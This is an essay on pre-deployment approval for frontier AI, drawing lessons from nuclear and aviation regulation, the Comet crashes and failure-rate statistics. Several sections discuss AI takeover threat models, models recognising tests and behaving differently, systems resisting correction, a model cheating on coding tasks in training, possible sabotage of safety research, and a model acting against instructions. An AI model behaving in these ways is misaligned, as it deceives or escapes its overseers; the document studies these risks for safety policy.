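# Lessons from nuclear power and aviation for approving advanced AI before deployment

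## What it means to approve a dangerous technology before it is used

Pre-deployment approval means that nobody may use or sell a product until a designated body has accepted the evidence that it is safe. Nuclear reactors, airliners and new medicines all go through this process, but frontier models mostly do not. These are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In the United States, outside checks on them remain largely voluntary. In September 2026, the heads of the big AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mainly on voluntary audits, and by December members of Congress had not settled which ideas to put into law, as the news agency AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

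Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In those four industries, a government agency commonly sets the acceptable level of risk, the developer must show that its product stays within that limit, and inspectors continue to check it afterwards. AI developers, by contrast, mainly govern themselves, with loosely defined limits and no continuous outside inspection.

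### Rules before harm and rules after it

An aviation authority acts before any harm when it keeps a new airliner out of passenger service until it has certified the design. Courts and regulators can also act after people have been hurt. If faulty brakes injure people, a court can make the carmaker pay them, and a regulator can fine the company or order a recall.

Holding companies liable after harm occurs has strong advantages. Nobody has to predict accidents, and the company, which usually knows its product best, has a financial reason to use that knowledge to prevent harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability is enough: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether it would be sued, and how much liability and regulation each cost to administer.

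A company's ability to pay damages matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing an accident that costs $100 billion. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year, and it will turn down a safeguard that costs $500 million a year even though society would gain from it. Lawsuits can also fail for lack of proof. If a criminal used an AI model to help write a virus, the victims would struggle to prove which model was used.

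Both of these considerations favour regulating frontier AI in advance. Developers' knowledge is a consideration against it, since they understand their models better than any government office does, though not necessarily well. Shavell concluded that society should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. In a formal model of the same problem, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on one. Airlines are already subject to both, since they fly certified aircraft and still owe compensation after a crash.

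*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, argues that regulators should require approval partly because they start out knowing less than the companies they regulate. An applicant must submit evidence to get permission, so the regulator can catch up before anyone is harmed. This only works if the regulator employs people who can interpret the evidence. The paper also argues that approval suits industries with extremely low tolerance for risk, and that developers already build frontier models in a fairly standard sequence, so a regulator could add checkpoints between the steps.

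### How a frontier model comes into use

Developers begin by training the model on an enormous body of text, images and other data. They collect and clean the data, then feed it to a neural network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on more than 100 experts. The network picks up general patterns from the data, and further training shapes its behaviour, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Because engineers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

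Testing overlaps with this later training, as developers train, test and adjust the model repeatedly until the results satisfy them. They test for useful skills and for dangerous ones, such as the ability to help with a weapon. They then connect the model to other software, which may include filters that block harmful requests and tools that let the model browse the web or run programs.

After that, the first people to use the model are often the developer's own staff, which is called internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to appear inside the companies first, and some never to be released. Employees use such systems to write code, analyse experiments and help build the next model. The internal version may also have fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes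 "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can read private code, run programs on company servers or launch training runs.

External deployment, meaning release to customers or the public, can also start small. A developer may let selected customers or outside testers use a model before opening access to everyone. Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so one of the standard remedies after harm is no longer available. When the developer keeps the weights, it continues to retrain the model and connect it to new tools, so the product in use a year later may differ a good deal from the one that was examined.

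Making the day of sale the deadline for approval would be sensible for most products, but it looks too late for frontier models. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that an unreleased model acted on a public website against its instructions during limited internal use, and that the company paused access until it had added safeguards. A rule tied to public release would not have applied. OpenAI has since acknowledged, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Kwon and Casper contrast internal AI development and testing with nuclear plants, where US government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and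 during testing.

OpenAI drew a somewhat different lesson from the episode, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so limited use under close monitoring is itself a way to find problems before access widens. That is a fair point against any scheme that relies on a single examination. The argument is compatible with approval in steps, where a developer needs one permission for limited use and another for general release, but it depends on any problems during limited use being small enough to fix.

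### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Approval of AI would have to guard against three kinds of harm. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as using a model to break into a bank's computers or plan a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a model writes faulty code and a hospital installs it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. By these definitions the OpenAI episode was an accident rather than loss of control, because staff were able to cut off the model's access.

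Bengio and colleagues instead group accidents and loss of control together as "malfunctions", and add "systemic" harms such as lost jobs or weakened human judgement. A decision about one model can't do much about systemic harms, which come from many companies and users adopting many models. They judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

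Each kind of harm requires different evidence. To judge the risk of misuse, an examiner needs to know what the model adds to a would-be attacker's skills and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. The risk of accidents depends on how often the model fails under real-world conditions. The risk of losing control depends partly on what the model would do if it had the opportunity, which is much harder to observe.

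Nuclear regulators already separate accidents from deliberate attack. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, has authority over both safety and security, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023). A reactor can run away physically, but nuclear regulation has no real counterpart to loss of control in the AI sense, where a system works around its operators' attempts to shut it down.

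Hazard, probability and risk also need keeping apart, because people use the words loosely. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. Probability is how likely the harm is over a given period or number of uses. Risk combines probability with severity, and in the simplest version it is their product:

risk = probability × severity

An accident that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would kill 1,000 people carries a risk of 0.001 expected deaths a year. So does an accident that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year and would kill one person. Many people would still work harder to prevent the bigger accident. Multiplying probability by severity is also little help when nobody can estimate the probability or set an upper limit on the severity.

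With AI it's easy to mistake a hazard for a risk. A test showing that a model can find security flaws in software identifies a hazard. The risk depends on who can use the model, what safeguards are in place and how much damage an attack would do. The same model can therefore pose a modest risk on a public website and a much larger one inside the company, with its filters off and access to the company's servers.

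### Why reactors and airliners

Reactors and airliners are the usual comparison for advanced AI because a single failure in either can kill hundreds of people who had no way to protect themselves. The other reason is that both industries need a regulator's permission to operate and now have very good safety records.

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by the deaths each would cause in a hypothetical town that uses one terawatt-hour of electricity a year. Running the town entirely on coal would cause at least 25 early deaths a year, most from air pollution. Gas would cause about three a year. Nuclear power would cause one every 33 years, or roughly 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, which makes coal about 800 times as deadly. The nuclear rate in Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) includes deaths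 from the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

These numbers are less certain than they look. The fossil-fuel rates are based on research from 2007, and the nuclear rate depends on the disputed number of later cancers attributed to Chernobyl. An average also hides the fact that most reactors have run for decades without a fatal accident, while a very small number of accidents account for much of the harm.

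Aviation has far more data. The UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO, *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*) and the airlines' trade association (IATA, 2026) both publish worldwide safety figures each year. Their counts for 2025 differ.

| 2025 | ICAO | IATA |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 38 million | 38.7 million |
| Accidents | 85 | 51 |
| Accidents per million flights | 2.2 | 1.32 |
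| Fatal accidents | 4 | 8 |
| Deaths | 387 | 394 (on board only) |

IATA's and ICAO's figures probably differ because the two organizations count different things. IATA excludes accidents that caused only minor damage and no deaths, but includes some charter and repositioning flights, while ICAO covers scheduled services. Fatal accidents are extremely rare by either count. IATA reports an average of one per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012–2016.

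Fatal aviation accidents are so rare that a single year's figures are weak evidence of how safe flying is. According to ICAO, fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

Approval does not explain all of this improvement. Both industries had regulators when some of their worst accidents happened, and much of the improvement came from investigators working out what had failed. Airlines now make nearly 40 million flights a year, which add to the experience the industry can learn from.

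The Ada Lovelace Institute cautions that AI has no perfect analogue. Three differences from nuclear power and aviation affect nearly everything that follows, and the first is that a frontier model has no defined function. A reactor makes heat for electricity and an airliner carries people between airports, so an examiner can list what each must do and the conditions it must survive. Users give a frontier model tasks that its developer never thought of, and no test programme can cover them all.

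Engineers also know the physics of reactors and aircraft well enough to calculate how a design will behave in conditions they have not tested. No comparable theory exists for AI models. Bengio and colleagues say that the inner workings of models are poorly understood and that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

The remaining difference is that some AI models can tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when they recognise a test. A wing under load in a test rig bends as it would in flight. Ordinary machines can be made to do something similar to these models. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut the exhaust fumes only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model can learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues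 warn that dangerous capabilities could then go undetected before deployment.

These differences leave three questions open. The first is whether trial and error, which did much to make aviation safer, can work for AI, or whether there could be a "first critical try", a first failure from which nobody could recover. The second is what keeps reactors and airliners safe, since approval is only part of the answer and has sometimes failed badly. If some form of approval makes sense for frontier models, the third question is who would examine them, at which stages, on what evidence, and with what power to refuse.

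## Why some AI failures might allow no second attempt

Engineers have learned much of what they know about safety by investigating why machines failed and fixing the fault in the next version. This method is slow, and some of the failures kill people, but it has worked well in aviation. Some AI researchers think it would not work for a sufficiently capable AI system, which could fail so badly that nobody could correct the mistake afterward.

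### How engineers learned from the Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner with a pressurised cabin, began carrying passengers in May 1952. During each flight the air inside pushed outwards on the metal skin, and after each landing the skin relaxed again. Repeated stress like this can crack metal under a load it would easily bear once. Engineers call this fatigue. Wilhelm Albert published the first article on it in 1837, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, but designers in the Comet's day still lacked good ways to test for it.

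De Havilland tested a prototype Comet fuselage at up to twice normal cabin pressure, though the rules required only 1.33 times, according to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's history of the accidents. In the summer of 1953, when Comets were already in service, the company put the same fuselage through another 16,000 pressure cycles before it cracked at the corner of a window. De Havilland expected a Comet to last 10,000 cycles, so the result looked reassuring.

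By then one Comet had already crashed. It broke up in a thunderstorm six minutes after leaving Calcutta in May 1953, killing all 43 people on board, and the inquiry blamed either the storm or the pilot's handling of the aircraft. In January 1954 another broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. The fleet stopped flying while de Havilland modified every part that anyone suspected. The suspected causes included engine fire, a broken turbine blade and fatigue in the wings, but not fatigue in the fuselage. Comets went back into service on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third broke up near Naples, killing 21.

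This time the authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. The Naples wreck lay about 3,300 feet down, so investigators concentrated on the one off Elba, and by the end of August they had recovered 70% of it. They also enclosed the fuselage of another Comet in a tank of water and pumped more water into the cabin to simulate repeated flights. The tank could reproduce the wear of a three-hour flight in five minutes, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*. After 1,230 real flights and 1,830 simulated ones, the cabin tore open at the corner of a window. That result helped the investigators decide where to search for more of the Elba wreckage, and within hours they found the piece of cabin roof where the first crack had started.

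De Havilland's 16,000-cycle test had missed the problem because the company ran it on a fuselage that an earlier test had altered. Doubling the pressure in that earlier test had permanently changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had been through this, and the FAA puts their real life at around 1,000 flights. A 1956 British rule required manufacturers to test for fatigue on a cabin not already used for strength tests. The Comet returned to airline service after four years, in a new version.

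Several conditions made it possible to learn from the Comet crashes. The crashes killed 99 people but left investigators, courts and manufacturers able to respond. Enough wreckage survived to study, and the authorities could ground every Comet for as long as the investigation took. Other jet airliners also had pressurised metal cabins, so what engineers learned about window corners applied to them too. Even under these conditions, the first round of repairs missed the cause and 21 more people died.

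### The argument for a first critical try

The worry that trial and error has limits predates today's AI models. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom argued that because nobody can learn from such a disaster by living through it, people must foresee these dangers and pay to prevent them. His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

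His list of dangers included a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, whose makers gave it the wrong goals by mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has since become the best-known advocate of the view that such a system would give humanity only one attempt. The argument has four steps:

1. At some point an AI system may become able to take control away from people if it tried.
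2. Before that point, people can survive a failure and learn from it. After it, a serious enough failure leaves nobody able to try again.
3. Conditions before and after differ in ways that matter. The later system is more capable, and it has an opportunity that no earlier system had.
4. Methods that kept the earlier systems safe may therefore fail on the first system that could take control.

Using that system for the first time is the first critical try. The phrase alone doesn't imply much danger, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Sipping from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because if it contained a deadly poison, the drinker would die and couldn't learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. The argument about AI therefore needs a reason to think failure has a real chance of happening.

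Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) draws on the history of engineering to explain why some failures of artificial superintelligence (ASI) might allow no second attempt. Its main example is Viking 1, a NASA probe that worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Nobody could go there to repair it, so its engineers designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help with its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the probe could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

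Developers can correct many faults in an AI model by retraining it or shutting it down, much as engineers could correct many faults in the Viking spacecraft over its radio link. Neither method works when the fault disables the means of correction, as happens when an AI system resists being corrected. Yudkowsky compares the radio link to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up but don't reduce its weight.

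Yudkowsky's other space example is NASA's Mars Observer, which went silent after 330 days in flight, three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel vapours, which built up in the pipes over eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers on Earth, but no chamber reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky adds that even the designers of the Chernobyl reactor had a written theory of why it should not explode, whereas AI developers understand far less of what happens inside their models.

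The space probes are more useful as an explanation than as evidence. The examples are all missions that failed, so they can't show how often a careful first attempt succeeds. They do show that a mission can have a means of repair and a serious test programme and still fail completely, which is enough to answer anyone who thinks either safeguard rules out such a loss.

### Ways to avoid a critical try

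Carlsmith asks whether there has to be a "critical try", meaning an attempt that people could not repeat if it failed. He ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", which roughly means that AI systems could kill or disempower all of humanity if they tried. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage, and people would have to prevent each in a different way.

| Form of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | How people might prevent it |
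|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries, without help from others | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents agree to try together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and block their means of coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at about the same time, without any agreement | Harder still, because blocking communication doesn't help |
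| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period, without any agreement | Catch and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks it is plausible, and worth working for, that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over. But the obvious way to restrain one very capable system is to use others. A bank might need an AI system to defend its computers against an AI hacker, and an army might need AI systems because its enemy has them. The more of this work AI systems do, the more power they hold as a group. Ordinary software, better defences and limits on communication between systems could all help, but he expects some group of AI agents to eventually gain a decisive advantage if development continues unabated.

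Many AI agents could try to seize power at the same time without planning it together. A war or natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many of them, and one agent's attempt could prompt others to join in.

Yudkowsky replies to proposals for balancing AI systems against each other that people would then have to get the whole arrangement right the first time. He also expects sufficiently intelligent systems to strike a bargain among themselves that leaves humans out. The first point is correct, but an arrangement that fails only if several separate safeguards fail is still safer than one that depends on a single safeguard, even if neither allows a second attempt. The second point is a stronger objection, because such a bargain could make all the safeguards fail together.

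A comment under Yudkowsky's post treats "first" and "critical" as separate properties of an attempt, which is useful for thinking about prevention. An attempt is a first to the extent that it differs from everything before it. Sending new astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is hardly a first. An attempt is critical if its failure would be unacceptable. Realistic tests can therefore make a dangerous step less of a first, while monitoring and backup safeguards can make it less critical. An approval body could ask for evidence of both.

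### What people can learn beforehand

Much of the argument between Yudkowsky and his critics concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often shifts from that claim to a different one, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments before then. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot from such experiments. They already have small-scale models of alignment failures, and he thinks they can study how an AI system might deceive its developers before any system is capable enough for its deception to be disastrous.

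Yudkowsky writes that earlier probes helped NASA and that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without them. He calls the stronger claim, that they were no help, a misreading. The engineers had learned a great deal, but not enough to prevent the failure.

Complex technical projects sometimes succeed on the first attempt, and Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example. People generally manage this by practising in situations that have lower stakes but are similar enough to the real one. He takes the core worry about AI to be that no such practice is available. He distinguishes this from the claim that there will be a critical try, meaning one where failure allows no second attempt.

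Practice may not work, mainly because the system being tested may understand its situation. Yudkowsky argues that lending someone ten dollars can't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a thief could see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. Similarly, an AI system that could not overpower people would know this if it reasoned correctly, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do once it could. Some current models can already recognise tests, which makes the comparison more plausible.

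Christiano answers that developers will keep training systems as capability gradually rises, rather than jump from a weak system to an enormously powerful one, so no method will have to keep working through a single drastic change. He also doubts that systems could conceal their abilities for long, since training favours models that do impressive things. He expects that by the time one system can do something extremely dangerous, others will have openly done something slightly less impressive.

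Yudkowsky uses France's Maginot Line to show why gradual change may not be enough to allow a second attempt. France built these fortifications from 1929, using lessons from the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest instead, faster than the French had calculated. The invasion was gradual in the sense that one battalion crossed the border after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between battalions.

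Gradual progress therefore helps only if warning signs appear early and people act on them before the next step. Christiano is not much more optimistic than Yudkowsky about how much time they would have. He expects that AI could go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition in years rather than decades, and possibly in months. He also thinks a takeover could look like an abrupt coup.

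Sam Marks, another of Yudkowsky's critics, avoids the idea of a single threshold. In a comment on the 2026 post he suggests that each new level of AI capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, until either the catastrophe happens or people can hand the problem to AI systems that will manage it properly. If p₁ is the probability at the first level, p₂ the probability at the second given that people survived the first, and so on, then:

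chance of avoiding catastrophe = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If two attempts each have a one-third chance of failing, the chance that both succeed is only 4/9, or about 44%. To keep the total risk below 1% over ten attempts, each would have to carry a risk of about 0.1%. Marks stresses that these probabilities depend on what people do with weaker systems first, including alignment research, strengthening society's defences and getting useful work out of the systems. He thinks such preparation could substantially reduce the overall danger, and that Yudkowsky has never properly addressed the best arguments for this view.

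Christiano concedes that developers can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. This may be the most important part of the debate for approval. Airlines lose passengers when their aircraft crash, but an AI system that behaves well because it has no chance of seizing power may sell well until it has one. A rule requiring the developer to show why the system will stay safe could supply some of the pressure that the market doesn't.

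Yudkowsky would not expect developers to satisfy such a rule. He argues that a good aerospace engineer would refuse to make a contagious virus that stops people ageing, because science has no adequate theory of how the finished virus would work. The methods that make space probes reliable would mostly reveal that the virus was unsafe. An examiner who accepted his argument would have to refuse permission for a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. The examiner would also have to decide before internal deployment, since a system able to take control could do so from inside the company.

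### Trial and error with bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) makes the most direct case that trial and error can still work for the next generation of AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named the essay after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay accepts that developers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed, so it recommends building many ways to notice when one has failed.

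The developer trains a model to be helpful and honest, and audits it several times during training using many methods at once. Some examine the model's internal workings, while others try to provoke bad behaviour. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the likely cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. Once the signs stop, the developer starts to use and release the model but keeps monitoring it, and looks for a cause again if a new sign appears. Anthropic has done this on a small scale. When it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found them cheating on programming tasks and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

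Anthropic says no single check is good enough to rely on, but it expects about half a dozen good ones to catch any dangerous misalignment in systems around the level of a human expert. This depends heavily on the checks failing for different reasons. Suppose each of six checks misses one dangerous model in five. If their misses are unrelated, only about one dangerous model in 16,000 will get past all six. But if a shared weakness makes all six miss the same one in 20, at least that many will get through, and adding more checks with the same weakness won't help.

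Retraining until a model passes creates a different problem, because the resulting model may merely be good at passing. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the severity depends partly on how likely misalignment was to begin with. For example, a set of checks might catch 99% of misaligned models and never reject a good one. If half of all training attempts produce a good model, only about 1% of the models that pass these checks will be misaligned. If one attempt in a hundred produces a good model, about half of those that pass will be misaligned.

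When a model passes its checks only after many failed attempts, there is reason to distrust the result. Anthropic thinks that a developer with a full set of excellent checks could plausibly retry thousands of times without much loss, but that with only two or three checks, even a handful of retries could lead to failure. An examiner who saw only the final results could not tell whether the model had passed on the second attempt or the two-hundredth, so the developer should also have to submit the record of failed attempts.

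Anthropic expects the proposal's main assumptions to start failing for systems that are substantially better than people at reasoning, because these could find ways around the checks that no human tester had imagined. It hopes that by then, trustworthy AI systems at about human level will be doing much of the safety research. Deciding to trust those systems is therefore also a critical try. The bumpers also share the weakness of Viking's radio link, because they work only while the developer can still notice a problem and go back.

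The proposal offers a plausible way to get further by trial and error than Yudkowsky expects, provided that competition leaves developers enough time to start again when a check fails. The essay acknowledges that they may not have that time. The proposal doesn't refute the argument for a first critical try, and the essay doesn't claim that it does.

### Harm that is hard to undo without a takeover

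A reader who finds all talk of AI takeover implausible still has reasons to doubt that correction after the event will always work.

The clearest case is a model with published weights, since nobody can withdraw it from use as the authorities grounded the Comet airliner. A regulator's refusal is fully effective only before publication. This justifies prior approval for any open model that might be capable of severe harm, whatever one thinks about loss of control, but not for weak models, which could do little damage even if they spread everywhere. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover, so for a dangerous model the regulator would need to check the developer's security well before release.

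Harm can also spread before anyone notices it. The Comets all had the same weakness, but they broke up one at a time because fatigue built up separately in each aircraft. The one lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900. Copies of an AI model don't wear out at different rates, so they can all fail at once. If an update caused a popular programming assistant to write the same security flaw into thousands of programs, criminals could exploit all of them before anyone traced the cause.

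The strength of this argument for approval depends on how quickly the developer can detect a problem and withdraw the model. For many products, starting with a small number of users would give most of the protection at a lower cost. Approval before any use makes more sense when even a small release could start something that withdrawal wouldn't stop, such as a computer virus that keeps copying itself after the developer switches off the model that wrote it.

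Some failures stay hidden. The storm is still the official cause of the Calcutta crash. After the Elba crash, however, Britain's aviation minister said he could not rule out a cause common to both accidents. If there was one, the first warning went unrecognised for eight months. An AI system might do subtly poor work for much longer before anyone notices. Anthropic is particularly worried that a model could sabotage the safety research it is supposed to help with, without its developers noticing.

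Hidden failures are a better argument for attaching conditions to approval than for relying on a single examination before use, because an examiner may also miss a fault that goes unnoticed for months in real work. A regulator can require the developer to keep detailed records, monitor the model and let inspectors see the results. It has to set these conditions before use begins so that investigators will have the records they need if a failure is discovered later.

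### How far the evidence carries over

Yudkowsky and his critics agree that people can learn something from weaker AI systems and that some later failure might be impossible to survive. They disagree about how well evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones. In his comment, Marks calls this disagreement quantitative and says that how well the evidence applies depends on how much time people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time and how similar the weaker and stronger systems are.

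It is hard to judge whether a test is similar enough to real use. De Havilland's Comet test fuselage seemed to have the same structure as the Comets in service, but a difference in their history, which engineers had no reason to think important, made the test result wrong by a factor of about 16. The Moon landing succeeded even though conditions on the Moon are very different from those on Earth, because engineers knew which differences mattered and could prepare for them. AI developers change many things between one model and the next, and they have no comparable theory for working out which changes are safe to ignore.

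Developers could still build up a record of how well their tests predict the behavior of new models. Before training a model, a developer could write down what its tests on the current one lead it to expect, and outsiders could compare the predictions with what happened. Christiano appeals to this kind of evidence when he says Yudkowsky would have lost many bets over the previous decade if he had made concrete predictions. A good record over several generations would be a strong reason to trust the tests for one more ordinary step. It would count for less at the first step where a system could take control, because no earlier system had that option, and Yudkowsky is right that nobody can safely run that experiment. An approval body would have to decide how much to discount the record, with no past case to guide it.

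## How small a risk can be shown, and by what means

Before an approval body can judge a developer's evidence, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set numerical targets so low that nobody could confirm a machine meets them by running it and counting failures. Engineers instead calculate the risk from what they know about the parts. This works well when the parts fail for unrelated reasons and the engineers have thought of everything that could go wrong. It is much less clear what an AI developer could calculate.

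### Where the targets come from

In aviation, the usual target is that each kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. British regulators arrived at this figure while certifying Concorde, according to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. Checking every hazard against that total would have been impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures of this kind and gave each an equal share:

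(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The target comes from one rough accident rate and two round guesses. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), a particular failure at this rate would have about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

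Less serious failures may happen more often. The FAA's scale runs as follows:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

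A design must do more than meet the number to pass. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with very few exceptions, and it rejects a favourable calculation if experience shows that the failure happens. In one of its worked examples, a catastrophe requires two faults. One is hidden and has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present, while the other has a 1 in 4 million chance of occurring on any flight. Their combined chance is one in a billion per flight, but the design still fails because the FAA doesn't allow the chance of the hidden fault to exceed 1 in 1,000. That limit prevents too many aircraft from flying when one more fault would cause a catastrophe.

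The American nuclear safety targets followed the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor's fuel melted. Within weeks, the committee of experts that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) urged it to consider numerical safety goals. A presidential commission also told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces what followed. The policy the NRC adopted in 1986 starts from people's health. For someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add at most 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. If about 5 Americans in 10,000 die in accidents each year, the limit for prompt deaths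 is one in 2 million a year.

An engineer can't easily design to a limit on deaths, so the NRC also uses figures for the plant itself. In 1983 it proposed that a large-scale core melt should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. It left this out of the 1986 policy, but NRC papers from the 1990s treat the same figure as a subsidiary goal for core damage. The 1986 policy suggested a limit of one in a million a year on the chance of a large release of radioactive material. NRC staff could not find a workable definition of "large" that matched the health goals, and NRC (1998) instead discusses a limit on large *early* releases, those that happen before people nearby can get away. In American practice, that limit is generally about one in 100,000 a year.

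The NRC told its staff to describe the American figures as "goals" and not limits, and to use them for judging its rules in general rather than for deciding individual licences. They are therefore less strict than Özcan makes them sound by describing them as levels that operators must demonstrate. The NRC also left sabotage out of its numerical goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, but promised to keep that risk very low by other means. Anyone trying to set a similar target for the misuse of AI would face the same difficulty.

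### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system has passed n independent tests without failing. If its true failure rate is p per test, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely, which leaves an upper limit of:

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit is 1% after 300 tests without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000.

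Showing a failure rate below one in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of flight without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Testing is far better at exposing a bad system than at confirming a very good one. For example, a system that fails once in 100 uses has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure.

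In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program that people's lives depend on, with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

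They also considered whether testers could save time by removing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the removal of one bug and on less than 0.1% after the removal of six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

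Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe about the future. If the tester starts with no other information and has seen the program run for t₀ hours without failing, then:

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has, on that evidence alone, an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. A tester who wants to claim more needs strong evidence from other sources.

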